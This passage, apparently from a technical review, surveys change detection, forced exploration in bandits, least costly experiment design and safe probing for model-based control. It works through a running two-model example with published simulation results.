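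*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) describes a monitor that chooses at each step between two experiments, such as a video camera and a motion sensor. The first is more informative but uses more resources. The monitor uses it while a CUSUM-like statistic is at or above zero, and uses the less informative experiment while the statistic is below zero. After a fixed maximum number of less informative observations, it returns to the more informative experiment regardless of the results. The designer can limit the more informative experiment to any chosen share of the time before the change. The detection delay still stays within a constant of what using that experiment continuously would give, because the statistic soon stays above zero after the change. The proof assumes that both experiments can detect the change, but the monitor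 would return to the more informative one even if the other revealed nothing.

### When nobody knows where the change will be

A camera that can watch only one of many places at a time may be pointing the wrong way when something happens. Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, study such problems, in which a change may affect only a few of the available observations and nobody knows which. They prove a limit for every detector. Suppose that, if nothing changes, the chance of an alarm before step m is at most α, with α no larger than 0.1. If the change is there from the first step, the average delay is then at least the smaller of m/2 and

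(1/20) · ln(1/α) / I_max,

where I_max is the highest information rate that any single action has for the change that actually occurred. An observer who knew what was going to change could use that action from the start. A real detector has to find it first.

Their detector takes a random action with a small probability ε at each step. Using only the observations from these random actions, it keeps a CUSUM for each possible change and takes the change with the highest value as its current guess. At all other steps, it takes the action that would be most informative if that guess were right, and it uses those observations to decide whether to raise the alarm. Its detection delay is at most 8·ln β / ((1 − ε)·I_max) plus the time it takes to find the right action, where ln β is the alarm threshold. In their bound, the time to find the right action grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ when ε is small, so taking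 fewer random actions can make detection much slower.

In a simulated network of 10 locations, the average detection delay was 30 steps for an observer who knew the change, 112 for the detector and 306 for purely random observation. With 25 locations, the delays were 31, 253 and 764 steps. The theory requires that, for each possible change, some action can reveal it and that, for any two changes, some action can tell them apart.

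Veeravalli and colleagues found several weaknesses in this work. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 160, and taking a fixed share ε of actions at random lengthens the delay by a factor of about 1/(1 − ε) compared with the informed observer. The false-alarm requirement covers only the first m steps, so a detector could satisfy it by always raising an alarm at step m + 1, which would give zero delay for every later change. The guess uses data from the beginning, so a long quiet period can bias it and slow detection.

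Their own procedure bases the guess on only the last w observations and takes a random action at q steps in every w. As γ grows, they let w grow and the share of random actions, q/w, shrink towards zero, and the delay approaches the shortest possible, ln γ / I_max. For any fixed γ, though, the random actions never stop. In the simulations, one action in 10 or one in 20 was random.

*Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random actions with a rule that favours data streams with strong recent evidence or few recent observations. The rule discards its averages at regular intervals because otherwise it would keep choosing whichever stream looked best before the change and rarely check the others. In simulations with ten streams, it detected changes sooner than Veeravalli and colleagues' procedure and much sooner than a fixed rotation.

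### Forced exploration in bandits

In all these sensing problems, observing one place carries no greater penalty than observing another. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only the reward of the one it chose, so checking an inferior action means giving up a better reward. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector for each action's rewards. The algorithm restarts after every alarm.

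Their theory shows why a good learner makes a poor monitor. Over T steps, an efficient bandit algorithm tries each inferior action only about log T times. A detector also needs about log T observations of an action to notice a change in it, so collecting them could take a large part of the whole run. Huang and colleagues therefore force the agent to spend a share α of its steps going through all the actions in turn. With K actions and N changes, the regret from these steps grows as α·T, and the regret from late detection as N·(K/α)·log T. The two are equal when α is about

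√(K·N·log T / T).

The agent doesn't know N, so the schedule uses the number of alarms so far, plus one. Forced exploration then becomes more frequent after each alarm. The total regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible if the changes are far enough apart for the agent to detect each one before the next. The method in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) also doesn't require N, but after each alarm it explores less and less often until the next one. This reduces exploration during long quiet periods but delays detection of the change that ends them.

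An agent needs forced exploration to detect a change that leaves its preferred action's reward the same. If one action has an average reward of 0.6 and another's rises from 0.4 to 0.9, an agent that takes only the first will never detect the improvement. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) constructs a case of this kind. It also describes the opposite case, in which every change noticeably alters the reward of the action that had been best. The agent can then detect the change through its normal work, and in one of the paper's simpler simulations, forced exploration only made the results worse. Huang and colleagues add that an algorithm needs no forced exploration if it tries inferior actions about √(T·log T) times on its own.

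Huang and colleagues' experiments give only weak evidence of a practical benefit. In runs of 100,000 steps, a small amount of forced exploration gave better results than twice that amount. In runs of 10 million steps with an average of 126 changes, the average regret was 20,729 with forced exploration and 22,260 without it. The detectors found an average of 121.8 changes with forced exploration and 120.9 without it, with the same average delay of 35 steps. They conclude that forced exploration is a useful safeguard over long periods. But each average comes from 20 runs, and the standard deviations of the regret were 3,531 with forced exploration and 6,533 without it, so the difference in regret is smaller than its standard error. Forced exploration was also very rare. By their formula, with five actions, each action was forced only about once in 35,000 steps before the first alarm.

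An agent with many possible actions can't check them all. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a small set of probes, chosen so that any change in the rewards alters the average result of at least one probe. In one of the paper's problems, the agent picks three of eight items and sees only the sum of their rewards. Three probes could include every item, but if one item's reward rose by 0.1 and another's in the same probe fell by 0.1, the sum would stay the same. The paper instead uses eight combinations that together determine all eight values, which is the same requirement as persistent excitation.

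They also tested whether to choose the next probe based on evidence. Both versions reserved steps for probing on the same schedule. One went through ten probes in a fixed order. The other did so for ten of every fifteen probing steps and used the remaining five for probes whose data suggested a change.

| | 50,000 steps, fixed order | 50,000 steps, evidence-driven | 1 million steps, fixed order | 1 million steps, evidence-driven |
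|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay of detected changes | 1,624 | 1,030 | 7,482 | 3,288 |
| Changes detected | 5.1 of 9.3 | 6.3 of 9.3 | 13.1 of 15.7 | 13.9 of 15.7 |
| Regret | 3,055 | 3,083 | 20,989 | 18,320 |

Evidence made the probes more effective at both run lengths, but it lowered regret only in the longer runs, where changes were far enough apart to allow repeated probing.

### Standing and triggered probes

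A standing probe continues whether or not anything looks wrong, like dither or forced exploration. A triggered probe starts only when suspicion rises, like the informative policy in the two-threshold rule. The running example shows how much a trigger can add. Suppose a CUSUM monitor raises an alarm at W = 6.9, and the policy uses dither of 0.1 normally but 0.3 whenever W is above 2. If the system changes from A to B when W is at zero, a standard continuous-time approximation gives these averages:

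| Dither | Increase in the variance of y before the change | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 always | 1% | 4,700 |
| 0.107 always | 1.1% | 4,100 |
| 0.1, or 0.3 while W is above 2 | 1.1% | 1,900 |
| 0.3 always | 9% | 530 |

The triggered version detects the change more than twice as fast as constant dither of 0.107. It disturbs the output no more, and its false alarms are about as rare, at roughly one in 700,000 to 800,000 steps. While A is true, W is above 2 only 1.7% of the time, so the stronger dither is rarely on. After the change, W soon stays above 2, and the stronger dither is on almost continuously. Constant dither of 0.3 detects the change even faster, but at this threshold it would cause a false alarm about once in 100,000 steps.

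About 1,600 of the 1,900 steps of delay pass while W is below 2, and only a stronger standing dither can shorten that wait. With a standing dither of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the wait would be about 160,000 steps, however strong the triggered probe. With no standing dither, the triggered probe would never start.

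## How much probing is worth its cost

A standing probe disturbs the system even during the long periods when the model is right, so operators have to decide how strong to make it. Most early research on experiment design took the input power as fixed and looked for the signal that would give the best model. In *Least costly identification experiment for control* (2006), Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues instead looked for the experiment that disturbs the system least while leaving the model's uncertainty small enough for the controller to meet its specification.

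### The cheapest sufficient experiment

Suppose a control loop performs poorly. The engineers add a test signal to the input for N steps, fit a model to the data and design a new controller from it. Whether the experiment was good enough depends on two sets of models. The plausible set contains the models that the data have not ruled out. Here it is an ellipsoid around the estimated parameters, and it contains the true ones with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The admissible set contains every system that the new controller would stabilise and control well enough, which means that at no frequency may the loop amplify disturbances beyond a given limit. The design problem is then to

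minimise the cost of the experiment, such that the plausible set lies inside the admissible set.

For a given N, the penalty for probing is a weighted sum of the power that the test signal adds to the output and to the input, excluding variation that was already there. The inverse of the estimates' covariance is N times the sum of a noise term and a test-signal term, and the test-signal term is linear in the signal's spectrum. This makes the problem convex, so standard software can solve it.

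How much probing is worthwhile depends on what the model is for, as the running example shows. Suppose a verifier wants to be sure that the emergency policy, with its gain of 1.6, is stable. If the current estimate is model A, the closed-loop factor a − 1.6·b is −0.6, and it must stay above −1. After N steps with dither of variance v, the standard error of this factor is about 1.1/√(N·v). A margin of three standard errors therefore requires N·v to be at least 68, which takes 6,800 steps with a dither standard deviation of 0.1, or 760 steps with 0.3. Estimating b with a standard error of 0.01 would require N·v to be about 150 times as large. If the verifier cares only about the deployed policy, no dither is necessary, because the noise alone is enough to estimate that policy's closed-loop factor.

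Bombois and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the main concern is disturbance to production, the experiment should be as long as the schedule allows, with a correspondingly weak signal. If the main concern is time, the signal should be as strong as the actuators allow. If both matter, the engineers can calculate the least disruptive signal for several experiment lengths and compare the results.

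Their numerical example is a simulated system with six unknown parameters. Its existing controller was complex enough that noise alone made the data informative, so they could avoid probing by collecting data for long enough. They calculated that 4,901 steps of normal operation would suffice. To check this, they fitted a model to that many samples and found that the worst system in the plausible set only just met the specification. The calculation needs an initial guess at the true system, which they took from an earlier experiment that was too short to meet the specification itself. To allow for errors in the guess, they repeated the calculation for 46 random systems around it, and the longest run required was 5,897 steps.

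A test signal was necessary when only 500 to 4,500 steps were available. In that range, a signal with an optimised spectrum cost between a third and a half as much as white noise that met the same specification.

These guarantees assume that the true system belongs to the model class, and the result for normal operation also assumes that the engineers know the system's order. The experiment is therefore not designed to reveal an error in the model class. It also provides just enough information for one controller, which may be too little for a verifier who has to judge a different one.

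### Accuracy where it matters

Application-oriented input design extends the same idea to any use of a model. Ebadat, Wahlberg and colleagues (2014), in *Applications Oriented Input Design in Time-Domain Through Cyclic Methods*, start from a function V(θ), the performance lost when an engineer designs with the parameters θ instead of the true ones. V is zero at the truth, and any θ with V(θ) ≤ 1/γ is acceptable, where the user chooses γ. Near the truth V is approximately quadratic, with a matrix of second derivatives V″. The plausible set then fits inside the acceptable set if

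information matrix ≥ (γ·c/2)·V″,

where the information matrix covers the whole experiment and c depends on the required probability. The inequality must hold in every direction of the parameters. Persistent excitation demands some variation in all of them, but here a direction in which V is flat needs none. Errors in such a direction are harmless in the sense that Vignola and colleagues gave the word.

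Ebadat and colleagues plan the inputs over a short horizon to meet this condition in the shortest time, while keeping both input and output within limits. They apply the first input, plan again, and stop as soon as the condition holds.

In 2008 Rojas, Agüero and colleagues proved in *On the Equivalence of Least Costly and Traditional Experiment Design for Control* that, for several standard problems, the lowest-power signal that achieves a required accuracy is a scaled version of the most accurate signal for a given power. If the lowest-power signal is too strong for the actuator, the required accuracy is too high, and engineers can calculate how much accuracy the permitted power allows.

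A specification is useful when "good enough" has a clear meaning. *Control-Oriented Identification for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Anderson, 2024) uses no specification and instead chooses the input that minimises the expected control loss after the experiment. In numerical tests, this method outperformed a robust form of dual control and two classical designs based on the variance of the parameter estimates.

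Sometimes the choice is only between a few controllers. *Experimental Design for Controller Selection in Synthetic Biology* (Palanques-Tost, Weiss and Belta, 2026) considers genetic circuits that regulate a cell, which researchers have to build from a limited set of parts. The algorithm calculates each circuit's expected regret across the candidate models, weighted by their current probabilities. It picks the experiment that should most reduce the lowest of these regrets, and stops once that regret is below a threshold. In one of three simulated cases, a therapeutic molecule reduces damage at low levels but becomes harmful when the damage is severe. The candidate models agree about mild damage, so only experiments that cause severe damage can show which circuit to build.

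In all three cases the algorithm needed fewer rounds than one that tried to identify the right model, and had a similar success rate. But the algorithm looks only one experiment ahead. If no single result is likely to change the choice of circuit, it calculates a benefit close to zero for every experiment, even when several experiments together would change the choice. It also requires the true model to be among the candidates.

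### Cheap tests after performance falls

When a controller starts to perform worse, the system may have changed, or the disturbances may have become larger. Only a change in the system calls for a new model, and fitting one is expensive. Mesbah, Bombois and colleagues therefore start with a small test in *Least costly closed-loop performance diagnosis and plant re-identification* (2015). They apply a weak signal, fit a rough model and check whether it belongs to the set of models for which the existing controller performs acceptably. If it does, they attribute the worse performance to larger disturbances. If it doesn't, they run a larger experiment to fit a new model, reusing the data from the first test.

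An earlier version of the method, in *Closed-loop Performance Diagnosis Using Prediction Error Identification*, could estimate the probability of a wrong decision only after the test. The newer method designs the test to keep that probability below a chosen level at the lowest cost.

They tried it on a simulated chemical reactor, with 500 samples per test and 500 repetitions:

| | Disturbance changed | Reactor changed |
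|---|---|---|
| Output variance (normally 1.47) | 4.27 | 2.37 |
| Correct diagnoses | 97% | 100% |
| Saving compared with a flat spectrum | about 11% | about 13% |

The saving in the second column includes the larger experiment. The results are encouraging, but the design had to recognise a mere disturbance only 50% of the time for the changed reactor, compared with 95% in the other case. An operator who doesn't yet know the cause could not adjust the required accuracies to suit each case.

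The operators also run the test only after performance has fallen, so a change from A to B under the plain policy would never trigger it.

### The bill for a single test

Whether a probe is worthwhile depends on what it prevents. If loss is measured by the variance of y, dither of variance v in the running example adds 1.33·v to the loss at every step while A is true, and collecting 6.9 nats of evidence takes about 55/v steps. Multiplying the two gives a total added loss of about 74 per test. Because v cancels, a strong, short test adds the same total loss as a weak, long one.

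If a wrong model does damage while the test is running, a short test is better, and the operators should make the dither as strong as the system can safely take. A longer test with weaker dither reduces the total cost of probing only if the system's own noise supplies some of the evidence. Under the policy that spreads its correction over two steps, noise alone separates A from B in about 4,200 steps. The probing cost under that policy falls from 69 at a dither of 0.3 to 34 at 0.1, and to zero if the operator can wait for the noise alone. Evidence from noise is also why normal operation was enough in Bombois and colleagues' example.

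### The best standing dither

For a standing probe, the operators need two more numbers. Let r be the probability per step that A changes to B, and L the extra loss per step while nobody has noticed. Each change then goes unnoticed for about 55/v steps, so the average loss per step is

1.33·v + 55·r·L/v.

The first term rises with v and the second falls. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, at v ≈ 6.4·√(r·L). With one change per 10,000 steps on average and L = 1, the best v is about 0.064, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.25. The delay is then about 860 steps, and each term is 0.086. The table keeps r fixed and varies L.

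| L | Best v | Rise in output variance | Delay in steps | Total loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 2% | 2,700 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 6% | 860 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 20% | 270 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 64% | 86 | 1.7 |

The calculation assumes that the operators know what B looks like. It uses the 1.33·v that the dither adds while A is true, but the same dither adds 3·v under B. It also ignores false alarms. A CUSUM monitor with a threshold of 6.9 and this dither would raise one about every 120,000 steps, or one for every twelve real changes, and each might lead to an unnecessary repair. Finally, it leaves out triggered probes, which would lower the total.

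The formula also overstates the damage when L is small. If nobody ever notices a change, the loss is only L per step, but the second term grows without limit as v approaches zero. If each discovery restores the system to A, the share of time spent in the changed state is the delay divided by the sum of the delay and the average time to the next change. With this correction, standing dither is worthwhile only if L/r, the damage an unnoticed change does over 1/r steps, is above 74, the damage done by a single test. At r = 0.0001, this rules out probing for any L below about 0.007.

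### The hardest number to know

Operators may be able to estimate r from maintenance records, and they control v. L is much harder to estimate. If the only damage is that the deployed policy is no longer the best one, L is small, about 0.045 per step with the earlier loss of y² + 2u². That loss also penalises the input, which raises the loss added by dither to 4·v. The best dither then has a standard deviation of only 0.05 and saves about 9% of the loss from unnoticed changes.

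The emergency policy can make L much larger. If it takes over once in 100,000 steps on average, and its instability under B then does 100,000 units of damage, L is 1. Because both numbers describe rare events, two sensible engineers could easily disagree about L by a factor of 100.

The square root reduces the effect of such errors. If the true L is four times the assumed one, the operators use half the best v, and their total loss is 25% above the minimum. An error by a factor of 100 in either direction makes the total about five times the minimum. But operators who assume L = 1 when it is really 100 lose about 7 units per step more than necessary, while those who assume L = 100 when it is really 1 lose only 0.7 more. An operator who is very unsure of L should therefore use more dither than the middle estimate suggests.

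Some operators may find it easier to set a limit on the delay. If they can accept a delay of 1,000 steps, v must be at least 0.055. This is a simple form of least costly design in which the limit on the delay replaces the controller's specification, but someone still has to justify a limit of 1,000 steps rather than 5,000.

### Exploration that fades

If the system never changes, however, regret theory supports probing less as data accumulates. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) studies linear systems with unknown parameters and quadratic losses. The learner acts on its current estimate and adds Gaussian dither, updating the estimate at the end of each epoch. Each epoch is twice as long as the last, and the variance of the dither in an epoch of τ steps is proportional to 1/√τ.

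The learner's total regret after T steps grows roughly as √T, and except in degenerate cases, no algorithm can make it grow more slowly. This result disproved a conjecture that regret could grow as slowly as a power of log T. Vignola and colleagues later studied such degenerate cases, in which the errors that feedback doesn't reveal are harmless.

The proof uses the same ambiguity as the running example. Let Δ be how far b lies from model A's value along the line of models that fit equally well under the best policy. To estimate Δ, the learner must deviate from that policy. Up to constant factors, dither of variance v adds v·τ to the loss over an epoch. The squared error in Δ is then about 1/(v·τ), which adds about 1/v to the loss over the next epoch. The total added loss is lowest at v = 1/√τ.

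Dividing that sum by τ gives v + 1/(τ·v), which has the same form as the loss from a standing probe, with 1/τ in place of r. The fading dither is therefore about right for an operator who, after τ steps without a change, expects the next change in about τ more steps, but it is much too weak if changes come at a steady rate. With all constants set to 1, the variance is 0.031 in an epoch of about 1,000 steps, and a change to model B would take about 1,800 steps to detect. In an epoch of about a million steps, the variance is 0.001 and detection would take 57,000 steps. If the system changes every 10,000 steps on average, five or six changes would occur in that time.

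Even for a fixed system, minimizing regret and verifying the model require different amounts of probing. Simchowitz and Foster consider rivals that move closer to the true system as T grows, because over a longer run even a tiny error in the gain adds up. A verifier with a fixed system and one fixed rival needs to incur the probing cost of 74 only once. Regret also does not count any damage the emergency policy might do.

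### The case against probing

Operators can also choose policies that work whichever plausible model is true. In the running example, an emergency gain of 1.2 gives closed-loop factors of −0.2 under A and −0.55 under B. The loop is stable under both models, and deviations shrink faster than with a gain of 1.6. Replacing the emergency policy would remove the danger without dither.

Robust design performs worse when the plausible set is large. To keep the loop stable for every b up to 10 along the line through A and B, the gain must stay below 0.65. If A is true, the output variance is then permanently at least 14% above the lowest possible, whereas dither of 0.3 adds 9% under the deployed policy. Kamaldar (2026) notes in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* that robust designs make a system brake earlier or move more slowly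 even when conditions are benign. If the uncertainty is large enough, they may not certify any action, even though a safe one exists.

Kamaldar's own method adapts to the data but doesn't need persistent excitation. It uses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the set of safe states and zero on its boundary. The proof follows a quantity

E = −ln(h/(1 + h)) + κ·V + parameter error,

where V measures the distance from the target state, κ is a positive weight and the last term is a weighted square of the error in the estimates. As the state approaches the boundary, the first term goes to infinity. Kamaldar chooses the rule for updating the estimates so that the unknown errors cancel out of the rate at which E changes, apart from a part that can only reduce E. The controller keeps the remaining rate of increase bounded. E therefore stays finite over any finite time, and the state cannot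 reach the boundary.

The argument holds even if the estimates never approach the truth. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control with unknown drag, the car drove at a nearly constant speed and the estimates did not converge, but the car stayed safe throughout. When a simulated robot followed a curved path around obstacles, the path itself provided enough variation for the robot's estimates to converge. Kamaldar also proves that the method always allows every action that a robust barrier design would allow.

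This is a strong objection to the view that safe operation always requires probing, but it rests on assumptions that the data may never test. The unknown parameters must be constant and lie within a known bound. The safety proof fails if that bound is too small, though not if it is too large. The engineer must also know exactly how each parameter enters the equations and how the input affects the state. In the running example, a could be unknown but b could not, so the guarantee would not cover the choice between A and B. The proof that a safe input always exists puts no limit on the size of the input, and the equations contain no random disturbances.

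Physics and experience may justify such assumptions about a car's drag well enough to make a probe unnecessary. The case for probing the brakes is stronger, because the method treats their effect as known even though wear can change it. A car that cruises for hours without braking collects no data about that effect.

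## Keeping probes within safety limits

A driver who suspects worn brakes should test them where there is room to stop even if they are much weaker than expected. Methods for safe probing take the same precaution. The controller keeps a set of plausible models and allows a probe only if the constraints hold under all of them and a backup plan remains afterwards. As data rule out some of these models, the controller can allow larger probes.

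Take the running example with noise that never leaves the range from −1 to 1, and suppose that y must stay between −4 and 4. Long operation under the plain policy has established the closed-loop factor of 0.5, but b could still be anything from 1 (model A) to 1.5 (model B). If the controller adds a probe d to the policy, the next output is

0.5·y + b·d + e.

Without a probe, an output of 4 leads to at most 3 at the next step under every plausible model. All outputs within the limits therefore belong to the safe set, and the backup plan is to stop probing. From y = 0, a probe of 2 is safe because it can push the output to at most 1.5·2 + 1 = 4. A designer who trusted model A would allow a probe of 3, which could push the output to 5.5 if model B were true.

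Suppose the controller applies the probe of 2 and measures an output of 1.4. The noise cannot have lowered the output by more than 1, so 2·b is at most 2.4 and b is at most 1.2. This rules out model B and every other model under which the emergency policy would be unstable. The largest safe probe from y = 0 rises to 2.5.

An output of 2.5 would have fitted every b from 1 to 1.5, so the controller would have learned nothing. If the noise is spread evenly over its range, a probe of 2 fails to distinguish A from B half the time. The controller can repeat probes of this size because they are always safe when they push against the current deviation. The chance that ten in a row all fail is about one in a thousand. A single probe would have to be larger than 4 to be certain to distinguish A from B, but no probe larger than about 3.3 is safe as long as B is plausible.

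### Tubes, terminal sets and recursive feasibility

Planning several steps ahead is harder because errors accumulate. A planner can account for this with a robust tube, which is a region around the planned trajectory. The true state stays inside the tube under any plausible model and any disturbance within the assumed bounds, as long as feedback keeps steering it back towards the plan. The planner shrinks the original limits by the width of the tube and keeps the plan within these smaller limits, so the whole tube stays within the original ones. Control engineers call this constraint tightening.

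In the running example, a planner might assume b = 1.25 and use probes no larger than 1. At each step, the feedback halves any gap between the true and planned output, then the noise adds at most 1 and the error in b adds at most 0.25. The gap therefore cannot exceed 2.5, and the planned output has to stay between −1.5 and 1.5. If b were known exactly, the gap could not exceed 2, and the planned output could range from −2 to 2.

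A plan can also meet every limit within its horizon but make a later violation unavoidable, for example by leaving a car too close to a wall to stop. Designers therefore require each plan to end in a terminal safe set, where a known policy can satisfy the constraints indefinitely under every plausible model. In the running example, the plain policy does this for all outputs from −4 to 4.

The terminal set also provides recursive feasibility, which means that if the planner can find a permissible plan now, it can find one at the next step. After carrying out the first action of the old plan, it can keep the remaining actions and add one action of the terminal policy at the end. This works only if the plausible set never grows, because the old plan might be unsafe under a newly plausible model.

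### Predictive controllers that probe

Designers using model predictive control (MPC) can make a controller probe by requiring a minimum level of excitation in its inputs. *Persistently Exciting Tube MPC* (2015) reviews early attempts. The requirement makes the optimisation non-convex and can leave the controller with no permissible plan. Some designs let the controller relax the requirement when necessary, at the risk of too little excitation. Another design steers the system into a safe region and applies a prepared test signal there.

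The 2015 design splits the input into a part that regulates the system and a part that excites it. The regulator treats the exciting part as a bounded disturbance and builds a tube wide enough to contain its effects. The optimiser chooses the exciting part, which must provide a minimum amount of excitation over a recent window. The designer must supply a suitable initial sequence, and repeating it periodically always meets this requirement. In simulations, however, the optimiser sometimes chose a different sequence and then had no permissible way to continue, so the final design has stricter constraints that prevent this.

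In a noise-free simulation, the estimator recovered the parameters exactly while the state stayed in a small region around its target. The simulations did not compare the design with other methods. The design assumes that the feedback does not cancel the excitation before it reaches the system's input, and the paper gives no general condition that guarantees this.

Treating probes as disturbances is simple, but it restricts them more than necessary. In the running example, the tube would have to allow for a probe in the worst direction at every step. With probes up to size D, the output could reach 2 + 3·D, so D could be at most 0.67. A controller that chooses each probe after measuring y can always use a probe of size 2 in the right direction.

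Many safe designs also depend on prior knowledge, such as a record of safe trajectories, a terminal set or a stabilising controller. *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026) presents a method that needs none of these and can start without informative data. It applies to stable linear systems, whose output is approximately a weighted sum of a fixed number of recent inputs plus noise. Only the weights are unknown. Because past inputs are known exactly, the controller can let the inputs fade to zero as its terminal policy, which requires no model. The designer must still supply a prior distribution for the weights, and the safety guarantee assumes that this prior is correct.

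The initial plausible set is a large ellipsoid of possible weights. At every step, the controller does the following:

1. It plans inputs that minimise the tracking error minus a reward for information. The plan must respect the input limit, keep the output within its limit for every set of weights in the ellipsoid, and end in the terminal set.
2. It applies the first input, measures the output and updates its belief about the weights by Bayes' rule.
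3. It looks for a new ellipsoid that lies entirely inside the old one and still contains the true weights with the required probability. If there is none, it keeps the old ellipsoid.
4. It recalculates the terminal set, which can grow but never shrink.

The two conditions in step 3 can conflict, because a larger ellipsoid is more likely to contain the truth but less likely to fit inside the old one. Liu and Khosravi therefore update the ellipsoid only when some size meets both. They also give each update its own error probability and choose these probabilities to sum to at most δ, even over infinitely many updates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights are then in every ellipsoid and the output stays within its limit for the whole run. The limit applies to the output before measurement noise is added.

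The information reward is the sum of the squares of the recent inputs, which corresponds to the sum of the eigenvalues of the information matrix. A plan that repeats one kind of input can therefore have a large reward even if the smallest eigenvalue stays at zero. To prevent this, Liu and Khosravi add a small, bounded dither and tighten the limits to make room for it. They prove that the uncertainty then eventually shrinks to zero in every direction, however small the dither.

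The reward also needs a weight, which Liu and Khosravi suggest reducing as information accumulates. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) replaces the reward with a soft constraint that pushes the controller towards uncertain operating regions. This constraint switches off once the controller has enough information for nearly optimal control.

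All of Liu and Khosravi's experiments were simulations. In the largest, the controller had 200 steps to follow a sine wave whose amplitude of 240 exceeded the output limit of 200. In the run they show, the output followed the wave poorly at first, then more closely, and stayed within the limit when the wave went beyond it. Over 200 runs with different noise, the plausible set shrank sharply once there were more measurements than unknown weights. It shrank faster when the controller minimised the expected tracking error than when it minimised the worst-case error.

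The worst-case version is also hard to compute. In a test with just two weights, a convex approximation cut the average computing time from 26.64 seconds to 0.26. Liu and Khosravi don't report how often the output broke its limit, so their case for safety depends on the proof. They compare only versions of their own method, so the simulations don't show how much the probing improved control.

### The gatekeeper

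A controller that is rewarded for gaining information may keep probing after the extra knowledge has stopped being useful. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) instead makes each probe a separate decision. The method is for robots with unknown constants, such as a drone's drag coefficient, that enter the equations of motion in a known way. The constants and the disturbances must lie within known bounds, and the robot must be able to measure its state exactly.

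At each planning time, the method first computes a backup trajectory to the goal, with a robust tube that satisfies the constraints for every plausible value of the constants. It then creates a pair of candidates for each of a range of durations, which were multiples of two seconds in the experiments. One candidate follows the backup trajectory for that duration. The other is an informative trajectory that the planner chooses for low cost and strong excitation, and it must rejoin the backup at the end.

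The planner designs the informative trajectory without accounting for safety. The gatekeeper then builds a tube around the result and rejects the informative trajectory and its backup if any part of the tube could break a constraint. It also rejects them if the mission's total cost would exceed a fixed budget. This total is the cost so far, plus the cost of following the backup to the goal, plus the extra cost of the informative trajectory. With a budget of 110 and a backup that costs 100, the first informative trajectory can add at most 10.

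Each remaining pair receives the score

exp(−λ·T) × predicted reduction in uncertainty,

where T is the duration and λ sets the preference for quick results. With λ = 0.1 per second, a six-second trajectory that reduces the uncertainty by 0.5 scores 0.27, and a two-second one that reduces it by 0.3 scores 0.25. The robot follows the informative trajectory with the highest score. If no pair has passed, it follows the backup for the shortest duration. Afterwards it discards all values of the constants that would require a disturbance larger than the assumed bound, computes a new backup and starts again.

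Naveed and colleagues measure uncertainty by the width of the plausible set. To predict how much a probe will reduce it before taking any measurement, they use the fact that two values of a constant can both fit the data only if the predictions they give never differ by more than twice the disturbance bound. In the running example, this guarantees that the plausible range of b will be no wider than 4/|d| after a probe of size d. For a safe probe of size 2, that limit is 2, but the current range of 1 to 1.5 is already narrower, so the predicted reduction is zero. Repeating the probe doesn't change the prediction, although ten repetitions would almost certainly rule out either A or B. When every safe probe is weak compared with the disturbance, this score can't be used to rank them.

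The safety guarantee holds by induction, because the first backup is safe and every trajectory the robot follows has a safe tube and leads back to a safe backup. The budget guarantee also assumes that shrinking the plausible set never raises the backup's cost. Neither guarantee ensures that a probe's benefits make up for its extra cost, because the gatekeeper checks only that this cost fits the budget.

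Naveed and colleagues tested the method on two simulated quadrotors and compared it with using the robust backup alone. For the quadrotor with one unknown drag coefficient, the plausible range narrowed by 88% and the mission's cost function was 17.5% lower. For the quadrotor with two, the ranges narrowed by 34% and 89%, and the cost function was 18.7% lower. One of these coefficients remained much less certain than the other because the quadrotor flew in a narrow corridor, where the gatekeeper had to reject many informative trajectories. Naveed and colleagues do not report the number of safety violations. Because the backup never updated its model, the comparison also can't show how much of the benefit came from deliberate probing and how much from learning during normal flight.

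A follow-up, *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026), makes this comparison on a simulated quadrotor and racing car. It tests the extended method, Dual-gatekeeper, against a controller that never learns, a passive one that updates its model from normal operation, and one with a weighted information reward. The table gives costs as percentages of the cost without learning.

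| | No learning | Passive learning | Information reward | Dual-gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, scenario 1 | 100 | 70.9 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| Quadrotor, scenario 2 | 100 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 77.7 |
| Quadrotor, scenario 3 | 100 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| Racing car | 100 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 14.5 |
| Lap time of the racing car | 244.9 s | 77.1 s | 77.9 s | 76.4 s |
| Reduction in the car's friction uncertainty | 0 | 99.45% | 99.97% | 99.95% |

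Dual-gatekeeper had the lowest cost in all four cases, but passive learning accounted for 81% of the reduction in the first quadrotor scenario and at least 95% in the other three cases. The results include no measure of spread, so the smallest differences may not be meaningful.

These tasks suit passive learning, because drag acts on a quadrotor whenever it moves and a racing car regularly uses much of its available grip. In the running example, passive learning under the plain policy could not distinguish A from B. The results are therefore little guide to the value of deliberate probing when normal operation hides the error.

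The results support treating probes as separate decisions. The information reward produced slightly narrower ranges than Dual-gatekeeper but always had a higher cost. On the racetrack, it kept the car on informative trajectories for 71 to 76 seconds of the lap, depending on the reward's weight, compared with 10.5 seconds for Dual-gatekeeper. Lap times with the reward ranged from 77.9 to 81.6 seconds, and the middle weight gave the fastest lap.

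### Checking a probe by simulation

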